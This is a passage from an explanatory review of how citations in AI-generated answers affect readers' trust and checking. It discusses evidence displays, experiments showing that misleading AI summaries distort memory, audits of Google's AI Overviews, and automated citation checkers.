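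Neither experiment tested a real page that supports only half of the sentence citing it. Readers would probably find this problem harder to detect than a broken link, because the page opens, covers the right subject and supports part of the claim.

### Displays that could reveal partial support

One way to help readers is to put the evidence next to the answer. *HANSEL* (2026) does this for web agents, which are AI systems that browse websites on a user's behalf. Its users could inspect interactive views of the evidence without searching for the pages themselves. When people reached the correct answer, they did so without leaving the interface in 23 of 46 trials with HANSEL and 2 of 42 with an ordinary display. They were also faster with HANSEL. These figures cover only correct trials, so they show that checking took less effort but not whether people made fewer mistakes.

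Showing readers less evidence could cause them to miss the unsupported part of a claim. *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification* (2026) describes a display that reveals evidence one piece at a time, starting with the most useful, until the reader has seen enough to decide. Five people tried it on 100 claims, alongside a display with a fixed selection of evidence. Stopping early saves time when a claim is fully supported, but when it is only partly supported, the reader may stop after the first piece confirms one half.

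Other displays mark the summary itself. *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations* (2026), which argues for showing readers what kind of support a sentence has instead of a simple yes or no, reviews three of them. They would treat "The drug reduced attacks and hospital stays" differently:

- Traceable Texts links phrases in a summary to matching phrases in the source. It could link "reduced attacks" and leave "hospital stays" without a link.
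- InkSync highlights text that seems to contain new information and asks the user to verify it. It could highlight "hospital stays".
- The facts&evidence system splits a passage into claims and checks each against web sources. It could give separate verdicts for attacks and hospital stays.

All three would help less when a summary drops a condition stated in its source, because the summary then has no words to mark. They also depend on software to find the unsupported part, and automatic judges are least reliable when a claim is only partly supported.

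Highlighting can also lower trust in the whole answer. Li and Aral marked well-supported statements in green and statements with conflicting evidence in orange. Trust fell even when an answer contained both colours, and fell further when it contained only orange. People also clicked less and spent less time on highlighted answers than on the same answers without highlighting. Participants rated only whole answers, so the experiment cannot show whether they distinguished the green statements from the orange ones.

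Most experiments with evidence displays ask people for an overall verdict. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), participants mark facts that an AI system has extracted from news articles as correct or incorrect. About 30% of the facts are wrong, and participants have either the original article, three relevant passages or an explanation by a language model to help them judge. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), participants decide whether to rely on an AI system's verdict about a claim and may open two pieces of evidence first. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) explains that keeping such evidence inside the interface lets researchers record who chooses to view it.

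These designs can test whether people catch wrong answers, but participants have no way to report that a source supports only part of a sentence. A direct test would mix fully supported sentences with ones that have an added result, a missing condition or an overly strong verb. Some participants would see only a link, others the quoted passage, and others the passage along with marks on the sentence's unsupported words. The researchers would count the faults people found and the supported sentences they wrongly rejected.

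### A wrong summary can affect what people remember

Even people who know the source may miss an error. In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026) showed people an animated video of a car hitting a pedestrian at a junction with either a stop sign or a yield sign. Between 24 and 48 hours later, the participants read a summary that gave either the right sign or the wrong one, then took a memory test.

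Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026) reports that accuracy was 83.6% after an accurate summary and 44.8% after a misleading one. It made no difference whether the researchers attributed the summary to an AI or a person. SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) states that the question about the sign had only two options. People remembered other details well, with 96.6% correct on whether the scene took place by day or at night.

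The summaries clearly influenced the answers, but they did not necessarily replace a memory. Someone who had never noticed the sign would probably choose the one in the summary, so the gap of 39 percentage points combines the help from accurate summaries with the harm from misleading ones. With 328 people in the analysis, probably split about equally, 44.8% is also too close to 50% to distinguish from guessing.

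The researchers introduced the wrong signs themselves by editing AI-generated summaries so that each misleading one described the sign from the other video. In a separate test, they had ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite write 20 summaries of the videos, and 19 did not mention that the car hit the pedestrian. In the memory test, the researchers did not examine whether people would forget an event that a summary leaves out.

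PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* describes an experiment that is closer to summaries of text. Participants read an article on elections in Thailand, drug development or shoplifting in the UK. After a short unrelated task, some read a summary by GPT-4o and others discussed the article with it. The summaries and discussions each had an honest version and a version with false information mixed in. Each of these four groups had 36 people, as did a control group. MIT Media Lab reports from its own research that misleading conversations produced more false memories than misleading text. Being able to question a chatbot about a summary therefore doesn't in itself protect readers from false information.

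These experiments tested memory, not the use of citations. The results matter most for people who check a summary against what they remember, such as someone who approves the minutes of a meeting or a police officer who signs a report. Once they have read the summary, their memory may no longer be a reliable check on it, so they would do better to consult the recording. A citation to the right moment in the recording would make this much easier. The results apply less to someone who reads an AI Overview on an unfamiliar subject, who has no memory of the source to distort.

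### Who benefits when few readers check

Citations can help people who never open them if someone else does. When a Wikipedia editor checks a reference and corrects the sentence, every later reader benefits. AI answers help less in this way because their wording keeps changing. In the audit by Xu and colleagues, the same search almost never produced an identical AI Overview on two different days, so when one reader spots an error, it usually doesn't help the next reader.

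Auditors can use citations to measure how often a system makes unsupported claims. In Google's Overviews, they found that about one in nine claims lacked support. An audit does not correct the sentence someone is reading now, but it helps readers if the company improves its system or if readers learn which kinds of answer need checking.

Experts are better able to judge a source, but they also lack time. *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026) surveyed 203 peer reviewers. Of these, 178 (87.7%) named time as an obstacle to checking citations, and 96 (47.3%) said checking took substantial mental effort. They mostly wanted help with finding and evaluating evidence, not a tool that would do the whole job. Some suggested showing source information in a pop-up card or sidebar.

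Automatic checkers could do more of this work. *ScientistCrew* (2026) describes a group of AI agents that write and check scientific papers. To test the checkers, the researchers pointed some citations at the wrong paper and widened some claims beyond their evidence, for example by extending a result on one dataset to two. The agents found every planted error in all three runs. They raised no false alarms about the unaltered citations and two about the unaltered claims. Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones, but the test shows how useful citations are to a checker that can follow all of them, since without a citation it would have to guess which source the writer meant.

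Citations have these benefits, but they also increase trust among people who do not check them. Some of that trust may be justified, if systems that retrieve pages make fewer errors than those that answer from memory. But readers in Li and Aral's experiment trusted answers just as much when a reference was invalid, and in the 2023 audit of search engines, the engine with the least accurate citations received the highest usefulness ratings.

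Removing citations would reduce this unearned trust, but it would also remove the most practical way to find unsupported claims. It makes more sense to keep them and have the system check each one before the reader sees the answer, which would also protect the many readers who never click the citations. Where a page supports only part of a sentence, the system could narrow the sentence or mark the unsupported words.
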